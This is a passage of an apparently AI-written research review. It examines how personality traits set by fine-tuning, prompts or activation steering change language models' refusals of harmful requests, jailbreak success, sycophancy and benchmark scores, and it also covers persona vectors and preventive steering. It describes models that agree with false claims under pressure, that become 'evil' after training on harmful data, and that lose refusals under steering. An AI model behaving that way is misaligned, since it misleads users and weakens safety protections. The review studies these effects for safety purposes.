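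The tests also differ in difficulty. A model may still refuse the plainly harmful requests in AdvBench after it has become more lenient in less obvious cases. The 300 direct requests include categories such as financial advice and political misinformation, where it is less clear what a model should refuse. Before training, Qwen, Mistral and SmolLM answered between 37% and 61% of them, so the rate could rise or fall substantially. The Oxford result therefore can't rule out weaker refusals in borderline cases or under a jailbreak.

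Differences in scoring may account for some of the remaining gap. The Oxford judge classified responses by whether they began to answer the request or showed willingness to do so, so its scores depend less on particular phrases than those from the phrase search. Ibrahim and colleagues checked the judge on 235 AdvBench responses, and it agreed with each of two human raters 91.9% of the time. The phrase search has no comparable check.

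Researchers could distinguish between most of these explanations by running the Oxford models on the later study's prompts and using the same judge for all answers. Because the Oxford team already has warm and cold versions of three models, the test would also show whether any loss comes from warmth or from fine-tuning in general.

### Newer models

*TrustMH-Bench* (2026) measured how often models refused harmful requests under several jailbreak methods. Two models specialized for mental health, SoulChat2 and Simpsybot, refused 64.0% and 65.2% of the time, while the general-purpose GPT-5.1 refused 98.7%. Training for emotional support could explain the gap, but so could differences in the models' size, age and safety training. Another mental-health model, MentalLLaMA, kept a high refusal rate under most methods. To attribute the gap to specialization, researchers would need to compare each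 specialized model with the model it was built from.

The personality-trained models in these refusal tests all date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5.1's high score shows that a newer model can be good at resisting jailbreaks before anyone fine-tunes its personality, but not how much of that resistance would remain after warmth training.

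## The same traits induced by prompts and by activation steering

Prompting and activation steering leave a model's weights unchanged, but they can change its scores as much as trait fine-tuning does. Fitz and colleagues lowered GPT-4.1's MMLU score by 17 points with a system prompt describing a careless person. The two methods can also have opposite effects. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B a conscientious and agreeable persona and then sent it harmful requests. The model answered 4% of them unsafely when the persona came from a prompt and 82% when it came from steering.

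These experiments don't change the model's weights, so they provide only limited evidence about fine-tuned models. A persona that is harmless in a prompt may still cause harm when a developer trains it into the weights, because training can erode knowledge or refusals regardless of the trait. In the Oxford study, for example, a warm system prompt reduced Qwen-32B's accuracy less than half as much as warmth training did.

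### Careless and careful personas on knowledge tests

Fitz and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-4-Maverick and two Llama-3 models. Each prompt described one end of a trait with a list of adjectives, all preceded by "extremely". The low-conscientiousness prompt, for example, asked the model to respond like someone who is extremely unsure, messy, irresponsible, lazy and careless, among other adjectives. The prompts strongly affected questionnaire answers. GPT-4.1's conscientiousness score rose from 4.05 to 5.00 with the high prompt and fell to 1.10 with the low one.

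The table gives accuracy in percent. The neutral prompt described the model as neither high nor low on all five traits.

| Model | TruthfulQA, no prompt | TruthfulQA, neutral | TruthfulQA, high conscientiousness | TruthfulQA, low conscientiousness | MMLU, no prompt | MMLU, low conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83.2 | 87.1 | 83.2 | 44.4 | 84.6 | 67.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 71.5 | 79.1 | 72.5 | 43.3 | 77.8 | 69.8 |
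| Llama-4-Maverick | 77.2 | 81.3 | 75.2 | 65.0 | 89.0 | 86.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.1 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 72.9 | 89.4 | 88.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.6 | 61.7 | 51.8 | 50.6 | 63.5 | 58.9 |

Low conscientiousness lowered GPT-4.1's scores by 26 to 39 points on TruthfulQA and on each of the five parts of ETHICS, a test of moral judgment. On the same tests, Llama-3-70B lost 5 to 29 points and Llama-4 never lost more than about 12. The paper reports losses of 20 to 40 points on safety tests for all three models, but that range is accurate only for GPT-4.1. On TruthfulQA, DeepSeek-V3 lost 5 points and Llama-3-8B lost none.

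The high-conscientiousness prompt improved almost nothing. It changed TruthfulQA scores by about 2 points or less and slightly lowered MMLU scores in all five models. Similarly, in BIG5-CHAT's trained models, low conscientiousness lowered scores more than high conscientiousness raised them.

The neutral prompt raised TruthfulQA scores in all five models, by 2 to 12 points, and the high-conscientiousness prompt always scored lower than the neutral one. High conscientiousness therefore looks harmless compared with no prompt but mildly harmful compared with a neutral prompt. The neutral prompt may raise scores because its repeated "neither" and "nor" favor denials, which are often the right answers on TruthfulQA. Since a prompt can shift this score by several points without specifying a trait, experiments on prompted personas need a neutral prompt as a control.

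### Acting careless or losing ability

A model told to respond like an extremely careless person is following the prompt when it answers carelessly, so its lower score needn't mean that it has lost any ability. Three other results from Fitz and colleagues suggest that much of the drop comes from following the instruction.

They also gave GPT-4.1 a combined persona with low conscientiousness, low agreeableness and high extraversion. On the questionnaire it scored 1.17 for conscientiousness, almost as low as the careless persona's 1.10. Yet it scored 83.7 on MMLU and 74.2 on TruthfulQA, compared with 67.8 and 44.4 for the careless persona. If low conscientiousness itself made the model worse at answering questions, the combined persona should have lost about as much. Perhaps the other adjectives drew attention away from those describing carelessness, or led the model to play a nasty but competent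 character.

The low-agreeableness prompt provides a clearer case, because its adjectives include "extremely immoral" and "extremely dishonest". One part of ETHICS asks whether an ordinary action is wrong, so guessing would score about 50%. Without a prompt, the five models scored between 63% and 72%. With the low-agreeableness prompt, all five scored between 38% and 45%. A model that had lost its knowledge of right and wrong would guess, and would score near 50%. To score well below that, it has to choose the wrong answer more often than the right one, as an immoral character would. (Answers that the scoring software couldn't read would also lower the score, but the same prompt cost four of the five models less than 5 points on MMLU.)

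The size of the effect also depends on wording. Fitz and colleagues rewrote the conscientiousness prompts in several tones, such as poetic and academic, and varied the order of the adjectives, the closing instruction and the randomness of the output. Averaged over these versions, the high-conscientiousness persona scored 13.5 points higher than the low one on TruthfulQA and 4.0 points higher on MMLU. The paper's text gives the MMLU gap as 14.6 points, which doesn't match its table.

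BIG5-CHAT's trained models kept their trait instruction during testing, so their scores may reflect the prompt as well as the training. The copies of Llama-3-70B trained for high and low conscientiousness differed by 4.5 points on MMLU. Fitz and colleagues found a 6.7-point difference in the same model using prompts alone.

Steering offers a partial check, because it adds no instruction for the model to follow. *ControlLM* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment, steered Llama-2-Chat-70B toward conscientiousness and concluded that this improved its reasoning. But the average gain was only 0.6 points, with scores rising on eight of eleven reasoning tests and falling on three. The GSM8K score rose from 50.7% to 50.9%. The largest gain was 2.8 points on AQUA, a set of 254 algebra problems, or seven more correct answers. *ControlLM* did not run the reasoning tests with the model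 steered toward low conscientiousness, so the results can't show whether a model reasons worse when it is made careless without an instruction.

Steering itself can also harm a model's performance. In the Handa comparison, steering Gemma-2-2B toward conscientiousness sharply lowered its MMLU score, but training did not.

### What a lower score on hazardous knowledge means

Fitz and colleagues also used WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Researchers usually treat a lower WMDP score as safer, because a model can't pass on knowledge it lacks. But the paper's abstract says low conscientiousness reduces safety, and lists the lower WMDP score as an example, along with lower scores on TruthfulQA and ETHICS.

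The careless prompt seems to have made GPT-4.1 worse at multiple-choice questions in general, with no particular effect on dangerous topics. The model lost 16 points on the biology questions, 19 on chemistry and 14 on cybersecurity. The average loss of about 16 points is close to the 17 points it lost on MMLU.

The knowledge did not disappear either. GPT-4.1 scored 84.4% on the biology questions with the combined persona, close to its 86.0% without a prompt, even though the questionnaire rated that persona almost as low in conscientiousness as the careless one. Someone who wanted the information could leave out the careless persona. If a fine-tuned model scored lower on WMDP, researchers would likewise have to find out whether it had forgotten the material or had only become careless about answering.

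### Extraversion and agreeableness

High extraversion lowered TruthfulQA scores by 9.4 points on Llama-3-70B, 6.8 on Llama-4, 4.6 on GPT-4.1, 4.4 on DeepSeek-V3 and 3.1 on Llama-3-8B. In all five models, the low-extraversion persona scored 6 to 13 points higher than the high-extraversion one. Low extraversion also scored higher in BIG5-CHAT, and this is one of the few trait contrasts that appear under both prompting and training.

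The effect seems specific to TruthfulQA. On MMLU, the high- and low-extraversion personas scored within 1 point of each other in four of the five models, and the extraverted persona did better in the fifth. Fitz and colleagues suggest that the extraverted persona is less honest, citing research that links extraversion in people to deception. But TruthfulQA doesn't measure lying. A persona described as extremely bold and assertive might score lower because it prefers striking claims to denials, since the striking claim on this test is usually the misconception.

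In their sycophancy test, they asked each model factual questions and then rejected its answers. The table shows the percentage of answers each model changed.

| Model | No prompt | High agreeableness | Low agreeableness | Low conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9.5 | 16.0 | 1.6 | 98.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 79.2 | 92.8 | 6.4 | 87.1 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 62.5 | 51.1 | 23.9 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5 | 40.0 | 13.2 | 80.7 |
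| Llama-3-8B | 91.7 | 91.5 | 58.1 | 83.8 |

In all five models, the agreeable persona changed its answer under pressure more often than the disagreeable one. Most of that difference came from the disagreeable persona, which changed its answer less often than the model did with no prompt. High agreeableness increased answer-changing in two models compared with no prompt, decreased it in one and made no difference in the other two. So these results don't show that making an assistant more agreeable makes it more sycophantic, but nor is making it less agreeable always an improvement, since a model that resists changing its answer can also keep wrong answers.

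GPT-4.1 abandoned nearly every answer when prompted to play the careless persona. The first adjective in the prompt is "extremely unsure", which may explain the result better than carelessness does.

### Sycophancy in Claude Sonnet and Nova Lite

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Floor*, asked whether a model's earlier safety training protects it from the effects of a persona. They compared Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is newer than any of the trained models described so far, with Amazon Nova Lite, chosen for its lighter alignment training. A simulated user confidently stated a misconception from TruthfulQA. The table shows how often each model agreed instead of correcting the user, out of 20 misconceptions for each persona.

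| Persona in the prompt | Nova Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 5% | 15% |
| None | 30% | 15% |
| High agreeableness | 35% | 15% |
| High conscientiousness | 40% | 15% |
| High openness | 45% | 15% |
| High neuroticism | 45% | 20% |
| High extraversion | 50% | 15% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that Sonnet has an "alignment floor", a level of truthfulness that a persona can't push it below, and that Nova Lite has none. If so, developers could safely customize Sonnet but not Nova Lite.

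The Sonnet result is more convincing than its small sample of 20 questions suggests. If a model agreed 15% of the time, its scores on seven independent samples of that size would typically range over about 20 points by chance. Sonnet's scores range over only 5 points, the equivalent of one question, so the same few questions probably misled it under every persona. The personas made almost no difference for these misconceptions, though a larger set with more borderline questions might still reveal a modest effect.

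The evidence that personas changed Nova Lite's answers is weak. The largest increase, with the extraverted persona, was from 6 of 20 answers (30%) to 10 (50%). Zhang and colleagues report p = 0.17 for this difference, using a one-sided Fisher's exact test, which counts only the chance of an increase at least this large. The usual two-sided test, which also counts equally unlikely decreases, gives p = 0.33.

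A study this small would probably miss a real effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual two-sided 5% significance level, the number of questions needed for each persona is roughly

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. For rates of 0.5 and 0.3, p̄ is 0.4, and

n = [1.96 × 0.693 + 0.84 × 0.678]² / 0.04 ≈ 93

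With 20 questions instead of 93, the chance of detecting the difference is only about one in four. If each persona answered the same questions, comparing the answers question by question could detect the difference with fewer than 93, but probably not with 20.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the individual comparisons are weak and rely instead on the fact that all five Big Five personas agreed with the user more often than Nova Lite did without a persona. They treat this as five coin flips all landing heads, which has a probability of 0.5⁵, or 3.1%.

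The five comparisons aren't independent, because they all use the same control score. If Nova Lite did unusually well on the 20 questions without a persona, every persona would look worse by comparison. If personas had no effect, the control and the five personas would be six samples from the same model, each equally likely to have the lowest score, so the control would come out lowest one time in six, or 17%. With 20 questions and a true rate of 40%, ties reduce this to about 12%, which is still about four times the published figure. The six scores differ no more than six random samples from one model would (a chi-squared test gives p = 0.8).

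The data can't support the paper's ranking of traits, because the personas ranked most and least harmful, extraversion and agreeableness, differ by three answers. Some of the prompts also failed to induce their trait. With the high-neuroticism prompt, Nova Lite's neuroticism score on a ten-item questionnaire fell from 2.0 to 1.0, so any increase in its sycophancy with that prompt can't be due to higher neuroticism, at least as the questionnaire measures it.

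The skeptical persona had the largest effect on Nova Lite, reducing its failures from 6 answers to 1. The reported p-value of 0.046 is also one-sided, and the two-sided value is 0.09. The effect is plausible because the prompt tells the model not to accept claims at face value, which is close to what the test rewards. But every claim in the test was false, so a model that disputed everything would get a perfect score. Adding some true claims would show whether the model with this persona can distinguish them from false ones.

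Zhang and colleagues also report that persona effects on one model did not predict those on the other, with a correlation of 0.006 across all their tasks. One would expect a correlation close to this even if the effects carried over, because Sonnet's sycophancy barely varied and both models solved all the GSM8K problems, which left little variation to correlate.

### Harmful requests under prompting and steering

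Li and colleagues had far more data and did find agreement between models when they used prompts. Their study, whose lead author also led BIG5-CHAT, used about 380 harmful requests in areas such as fraud, violence and malware. They tested 25 personas on four models, and ten of those personas on two other models that reason at length before answering. Llama Guard 3, another model, classified each answer as safe or unsafe.

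The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers. The averages cover 24 personas and exclude the neutral one, for which the paper reports no steered result on these four models.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Persona prompts, average | Steered personas, average | Steered personas, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3 | 17.3 | 61.8 | 8.7 to 81.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.7 | 31.6 | 10.8 | 9.5 to 11.7 |
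| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8 | 25.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 to 44.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3 | 28.9 | 3.5 | 1.5 to 5.2 |

When the personas were set by a prompt, their ranking by unsafe answers was similar across models, with rank correlations between pairs of models ranging from 0.71 to 0.96. On every model, the low-conscientiousness persona led to unsafe answers to 35% to 47% of requests, compared with 3% to 10% for the high-agreeableness persona. Whether warmth weakens refusals is disputed, and here the effect varied by model. Compared with the neutral prompt, the high-agreeableness prompt, which described a kind, warm and cooperative person, led to slightly fewer unsafe answers on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma but somewhat more on the Qwen models.

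This agreement may show only that the models understand the same words in the same way. The low-conscientiousness prompt describes someone careless, negligent and impulsive, who would be less likely to stop and refuse. The Machiavellian and narcissist personas help separate the effect of the wording from that of the traits, because they had identical levels on all five traits but different descriptions in their prompts. Their results differed by more than 11 points on both models. On Llama-3.1-8B the narcissist was more dangerous, at 35.0% against 23.5%, while on Gemma the Machiavellian was more dangerous, at 51.3% against 39.9%.

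The result for another persona, Calm Authority, is harder to explain. Li and colleagues define it as high in conscientiousness and agreeableness and low in neuroticism. Gemma gave unsafe answers to between 7% and 19% of requests with each of those traits alone, but to 47.8% with the combination. The traits may interact, or the prompt may include something about authority that the list of traits leaves out.

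Adding five harmless example conversations in the persona's voice to the prompt cut Gemma's average from 31.6% to 2.8%, but Qwen3.5-9B's only from 25.2% to 22.5%. On Llama-3.1-8B, harmless examples without a persona left the rate slightly below the unprompted model's, so examples of ordinary helpful behavior may partly offset a dangerous persona.

### When steering reverses the order

On Llama-3.1-8B, steering produced a very different ranking. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for personas that change a single trait.

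| Trait | Prompt, high | Prompt, low | Steering, high | Steering, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 10.5 | 10.8 | 81.0 | 40.7 |
| Conscientiousness | 5.4 | 41.4 | 77.2 | 29.5 |
| Extraversion | 5.6 | 20.9 | 48.0 | 62.5 |
| Agreeableness | 2.7 | 11.3 | 72.3 | 45.3 |
| Neuroticism | 31.3 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 62.5 |

For conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, the end of the trait that is more dangerous under prompting is the safer one under steering. For extraversion, the low end is more dangerous with either method. Prompting for a persona with high conscientiousness and high agreeableness produced unsafe answers to 3.7% of requests, barely more than the neutral prompt. Steering toward the same persona raised the rate to 81.8%, the highest of any persona on that model.

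The difference might arise simply because steering produced a stronger personality than prompting did. To check this, Li and colleagues compared how strongly the personas came across in answers to harmless everyday requests. Of the steering strengths they tried, the one used in the main experiment matched the persona prompts best. So the conscientious, agreeable persona was not dangerous merely because steering expressed it much more strongly than the prompt did. They matched the average over three personas rather than each one separately, so some difference in strength could remain, but probably not enough to explain the rise from 4% to 82%.

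However, much of the increase in unsafe answers doesn't depend on the trait. All ten personas steered on a single trait gave unsafe answers more often than the model did with the neutral prompt (3.3%). The high and low ends of a trait use the same vector with opposite signs, yet both ends of conscientiousness raised the rate, to 77% and 29%. Steering in almost any direction seems to weaken the model's refusals, and the trait changes how much. Without a control that steers with random vectors of the same length, we can't say how much of the 81.8% is due to conscientiousness and agreeableness.

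The paper calls the change in ranking an inversion, which is too strong for the full set of personas. Across all 24, the rank correlation between prompting and steering on Llama-3.1-8B was −0.37 (p = 0.07). The correlation was −0.90 in a test of five selected personas at low steering strengths. The data support a weaker conclusion, that a persona's safety under prompting does little to predict its safety under steering.

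Results from the other models are harder to interpret. Steered personas on Gemma averaged 10.8%, compared with 10.7% for the neutral prompt, and Qwen3.5-27B's steered average was slightly below its neutral rate. Li and colleagues suggest that these models resist steering, but the steering may also have been too weak to give them a personality at all. The added vectors had the same length in every model, but activations can be much larger in some models than in others. The researchers checked persona strength only on Llama-3.1-8B, so an unchanged rate in another model isn't good evidence that it is safe.

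The ranking of steered personas by danger also differed between models. The conscientious, agreeable persona had the highest rate on Llama-3.1-8B and the lowest on Qwen3.5-27B, although the Qwen rates were all so low that their order means little. The paper's rates for each persona give a rank correlation of only about 0.2 between Llama and Gemma, but one of its tables lists the correlation as 0.70, which would contradict the paper's main conclusion.

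With persona prompts, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B gave unsafe answers to 21.5% and 23.3% of requests, similar to the rates for models that don't reason at length. Steering affected the two models differently. On the DeepSeek model, the conscientious, agreeable persona again had the highest rate of unsafe answers, at 60.0%, compared with 28.8% for the neutral persona. On QwQ, the steered personas averaged 9.3% and differed little from one another. These tests used four times the steering strength of the main experiment. At the standard strength, the DeepSeek model's rate was 51.2% for the conscientious, agreeable persona, well above the 33.8% for the careless persona.

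It isn't clear whether a trained model would behave more like a prompted one or a steered one. Like steering, training changes a model's activations without adding a description to the prompt. But the training examples show what a person with the trait would say, so they also convey the trait's meaning, as a prompt does. Sending the same 380 requests to a copy of Llama-3.1-8B trained to be conscientious and agreeable, and to a neutral control, would show whether prompting or steering better predicts the effects of training on that model.

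## Measurements of trait directions inside the model

The vectors that steer a model can also be used to measure its traits. Projecting the model's activations onto a trait direction before and after fine-tuning shows how far training moved the model toward that trait. Comparing two trait directions shows whether moving toward one trait also moves the model toward the other.

Researchers have used these measurements, with some success, to flag risky training data and to keep models from learning unwanted traits. The measurements have been less useful for explaining side effects. One explanation for why warmth training weakens refusals is that the directions for warmth and compliance overlap, but the overlap measured so far is mostly too small to account for the effect.

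### Finding a direction and comparing two

At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe the usual way to find a trait direction in these activations. Researchers prompt a model to answer questions in a way that shows the trait, then in a way that shows its opposite, and a second model filters out answers that miss the target. They run the model under study on both sets and average its activations over all the response tokens in each. The direction is the difference:

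v = mean(trait responses) − mean(opposite responses)

Anything the two sets share cancels out, but the direction includes any systematic difference between them, such as length or formality, along with the trait.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions u and v agree:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose a model had only two activations per token. If they average (5, 6) on warm replies and (2, 2) on neutral ones, the warmth direction is the difference, (3, 4). If they average (7, 2) on replies that comply with harmful requests and (3, −1) on refusals, the compliance direction is (4, 3). Both directions have length 5, so their cosine similarity is (3×4 + 4×3) / 25 = 0.96. Training that moved the activations 10 units along the warmth direction would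 also move them 9.6 units along the compliance direction. If the cosine similarity were 0.05, the same training would move them only 0.5 units along the compliance direction.

Measured cosines are usually much smaller. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012, so values of a few hundredths are hard to distinguish from no relationship.

The similarity between two directions can also depend on the layer. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, the directions for agreeing with a user who is right and agreeing with one who is wrong had a cosine of about 0.99 in early layers and below 0.2 in middle layers. An average over layers could hide this change. Studies also read activations at different token positions, so cosines from different papers aren't directly comparable. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026),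 for example, uses the last token before the reply begins.

### *Persona Vectors* and later tests of it

In Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues applied this method to evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They defined an "evil" response as one that actively seeks to harm, manipulate or cause suffering. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026), the paper found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning shifted a model along a trait's direction and how much of that trait the model then showed. *Persona Vectors* also proposed projecting training data onto the directions to flag suspicious datasets before training.

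Its third proposal, preventive steering, sounds backwards. Researchers add the evil vector to the model's activations while it trains on evil data:

h_steered = h + εv

where h is the activation at one layer and ε sets the strength. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training has less reason to build it into the weights. The researchers then remove the vector before anyone uses the model.

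Grant and colleagues independently tested preventive steering on Qwen2.5-7B. Training on strongly evil responses gave the model an evil score of 91.7 out of 100, which preventive steering cut to 33.3 at ε = 2 and 2.8 at ε = 9. Steering with a random vector of the same length left the score at 98% of its unsteered value, so the defense depends on the vector's direction. But preventive steering can keep a model from learning harmless habits. When every evil training response was in capital letters, the unsteered model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals and the steered model 50.8%. Preventive steering also did little to reduce hallucination, lowering the score from 99.3 to 86.0.

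Their results also suggest that a shift along a direction may track behavior across models trained in the same way but be a poor guide when the training methods differ. Undefended training moved the model's activations 5.7 units from the original model toward evil. Training with preventive steering moved them 7.0 units in the opposite direction, while inoculation prompting, which requests the trait during training, moved them 2.2 units toward evil. Yet the two defended models had similar evil scores, 33.3 and 31.6.

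Grant and colleagues altered the training signal to test whether the direction plays a causal role. Forcing the signal away from evil kept the evil score at 0.5 after one pass through evil data, compared with 90.0 without the change. Forcing it toward evil on harmless data produced a score of 97.7, though forced amplification also made replies much less coherent. Removing the part of the signal along the evil direction barely changed the score (89.6). A push along the direction can therefore produce the trait, but training can reach the same behavior without one.

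### What preventive steering does to knowledge and refusals

In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025), two of the original researchers, taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on them from about 6% to 93% but also made it hallucinate more. Preventive steering strong enough to return hallucination to its original level left accuracy at 79% and preserved MMLU scores. Subtracting the vector from the finished model instead left accuracy at 37% and substantially lowered MMLU scores. On harmless medical data, preventive steering had a negligible effect on MMLU. Chen and Arditi describe the side effects of preventive steering as minor, though accuracy on the new facts was 14 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

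A stable MMLU score is a poor guide to refusals. In November 2026, Tang, Murillo and colleagues trained three models on hallucination data and on sycophancy data, with steering of various strengths (*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*). MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points as the strength increased. For the models trained on hallucination data, the table compares results without steering and at the strongest setting.

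| Model | Attack success rate, no steering (%) | Attack success rate, steered (%) | Hallucination score, steered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0 | 22.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3 | 4.4 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2 | 6.3 | 70.0 |

The vector restored refusals far more than it prevented hallucination. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data had weakened refusals and that steering mostly reversed this. When the same models were trained on sycophancy data instead, attacks succeeded only 8%, 20% and 48% of the time before any steering. A plausible reason for the difference is that hallucination data shows a model answering questions it should decline, which is close to what an attacker wants.

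With the sycophancy vector, the changes were smaller and differed between tests. On Qwen2.5-14B, the attack success rate showed no net change, while compliance on another set of unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single training run, and the study had no random-vector control.

Samyani, Azarbal and colleagues (2026) report in *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation* that preventive steering also worked better than inoculation prompting at keeping a 2-billion-weight model from becoming sycophantic on mathematics problems. In two of their other experiments, both methods eliminated misaligned answers. However, a commenter pointed out that only 1.4% and 2.6% of answers were misaligned without either method, measured on eight questions.

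### Screening training data in advance

If a dataset projects strongly onto an unwanted trait, a developer could discard it before training. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested how informative these projections are, using Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 model. They first trained it on wrong answers to mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports questions. Worse answers projected more strongly onto dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism, and made the model more misaligned on unrelated questions. When the training questions were mathematical, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% to over 60%.

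A harder test used two datasets for each of 12 false facts about recent events. For one, the researchers instructed a model to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described a world in which the fact was true. They removed both sets of instructions before training. The first dataset caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, but the two had similar projections on every trait. The projections could therefore be used to detect that the data was false, but not to predict which dataset would cause more misalignment.

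Ordinary content filters did worse, flagging at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset. Screening with trait directions is therefore useful for finding data that openly shows a trait. It would be less suited to warm replies, because it would detect the warmth the developer wants rather than the side effects they need to know about.

### Three explanations of the side effects

Researchers have proposed three ways training one trait could change another behavior. All three can operate at once, but they lead to different predictions.

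- **Co-occurrence.** Warm replies in the training data also tend to comply, so a model that learns one learns the other. Changing the data so that warm replies often refuse should remove the side effect while leaving the model warm.
- **Overlapping directions.** Warmth and compliance have similar directions in the original model, so moving toward one moves it toward the other. The cosine in the original model should predict the size of the side effect, and the effect should run both ways.
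- **An inferred character.** The model treats its training examples as evidence about who is speaking and takes on the rest of that character. The same replies should have different side effects if the context suggests a different speaker.

### Testing the overlap explanation

Cheung and Yang expected ordinary warmth training to leave the warmth and compliance directions aligned. They expected their paired data, in which disagreeable users receive warm, calming replies, to separate the two. The table shows the absolute cosine between the directions, averaged across layers after excluding the highest and lowest quarters of the values.

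| Model | Original | Warm | Paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.846 | 0.029 | 0.026 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.074 | 0.037 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.049 | 0.021 | 0.017 |

Warmth training lowered the cosine on all four models, even though it made two of them answer harmful requests more often. The paired version had a lower cosine than the warm one on three models, by 0.004 at most, and a higher cosine on Qwen, by 0.014. Cheung and Yang call this evidence exploratory and consistent with their account, but it is at least as consistent with disagreeable users making no difference to the cosine.

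The original models' cosines provide a better test because training starts from those models. In Qwen, a move of 10 units toward warmth would shift the model by about 0.7 units along the compliance direction, which seems too little to explain why warmth training weakened its refusals. Llama's large cosine would suggest a big rise in compliance, but compliance fell. This is weaker evidence against the explanation, because the original Llama already answered nearly every request.

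Llama's value of 0.846 may not reflect warmth and compliance at all. The researchers derived the compliance direction from 100 harmful requests that Llama had answered and 54 it had refused, and they used the same examples for Qwen, Mistral and SmolLM. For those three models, the direction therefore separates requests that Llama answered from requests that Llama refused. The warmth direction may partly measure subject matter, because its warm examples were emotional conversations and its neutral ones were about unemotional topics. The table also leaves out the sign, so a large value could mean that warmth opposed compliance.

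Li and colleagues, who found that prompting and steering can reverse which personas are dangerous, also compared trait directions with a direction for refusal. On Llama-3.1-8B, the conscientiousness direction pointed furthest away from refusal, and only the neuroticism direction pointed toward it. This fits two of their most surprising steering results, that the conscientious persona was dangerous and that the neurotic one was relatively safe.

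Even on that model, the trait directions only partly match the safety results. Extraversion doesn't point toward refusal, so steering toward high extraversion should have been at least as dangerous as steering toward low extraversion, but it produced fewer unsafe answers. Openness was more dangerous than conscientiousness, even though it points away from refusal less. And if steering toward high conscientiousness moves the model away from refusal, steering toward low conscientiousness should move it closer, but it also weakened refusals.

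The explanation held only partly in other models. Li and colleagues report the same signs for single traits on Qwen3.5-9B, but combinations of traits did not behave as the sum of their directions. On Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-27B, steering produced nearly the same rate of unsafe answers whatever the persona, so there was little variation for the directions to explain. The pattern of cosines among the five trait directions was almost the same in all four models, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.99, so the relationships among the traits can't be what made Llama so much more vulnerable.

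The same paper also compared the activations that different methods produce. Persona prompts with and without example conversations produced similar activations in the layers most relevant to safety, with cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.92. Activations from steering had cosine similarities of only 0.11 to 0.20 with those from prompting. A direction that predicts the effects of steering may therefore not predict the effects of a prompt. The comparison did not include trained models.

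### Are the trait directions linked?

Studies disagree about how separate the Big Five directions are. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* found them nearly perpendicular, while *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found links between some pairs, such as agreeableness and openness. Both can be roughly right, because the average cosine between traits can be small even when some pairs have larger positive or negative values. Li and colleagues measured an average of about 0.09 on Llama, but neuroticism had a negative cosine with both conscientiousness and extraversion.

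Developers can't simply remove the links. When *Activation-Space Personality Steering* forced the directions to be perpendicular, steering became much less effective.

The links between traits in models only loosely match those in humans. Psychologists often group conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism together, and extraversion with openness. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) steered one trait at a time and checked whether the others moved as this grouping predicts. The other traits moved as predicted in 46% of cases, and no model fitted the whole pattern.

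Sycophancy doesn't clearly belong with kindness. In preliminary results on four small models, *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) found that the direction for sycophancy was closest to the one for extraversion. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, found a similar pattern in models' behavior. They trained or prompted models to show each of 24 traits and measured the effects on the others. Sycophancy rose and fell with narcissism, power-seeking and a taste for risk, while agreeableness and care for the user formed a separate group.

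That study also provides a test of overlap that needs no activations. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so if overlap causes side effects, training for trait A should affect trait B about as much as training for B affects A. The two effects were barely correlated with supervised fine-tuning (a rank correlation of 0.18) and more strongly correlated with reinforcement learning (0.56). Grant and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in preventive steering. The evil vector cut a model's sycophancy score from 94.1 to 59.2, but a sycophancy vector of the same strength cut the evil score only from 91.7 to 81.4. Overlap may contribute to side effects, especially in reinforcement learning, but it can't be the main cause of these one-sided ones.

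### Traits that occur together

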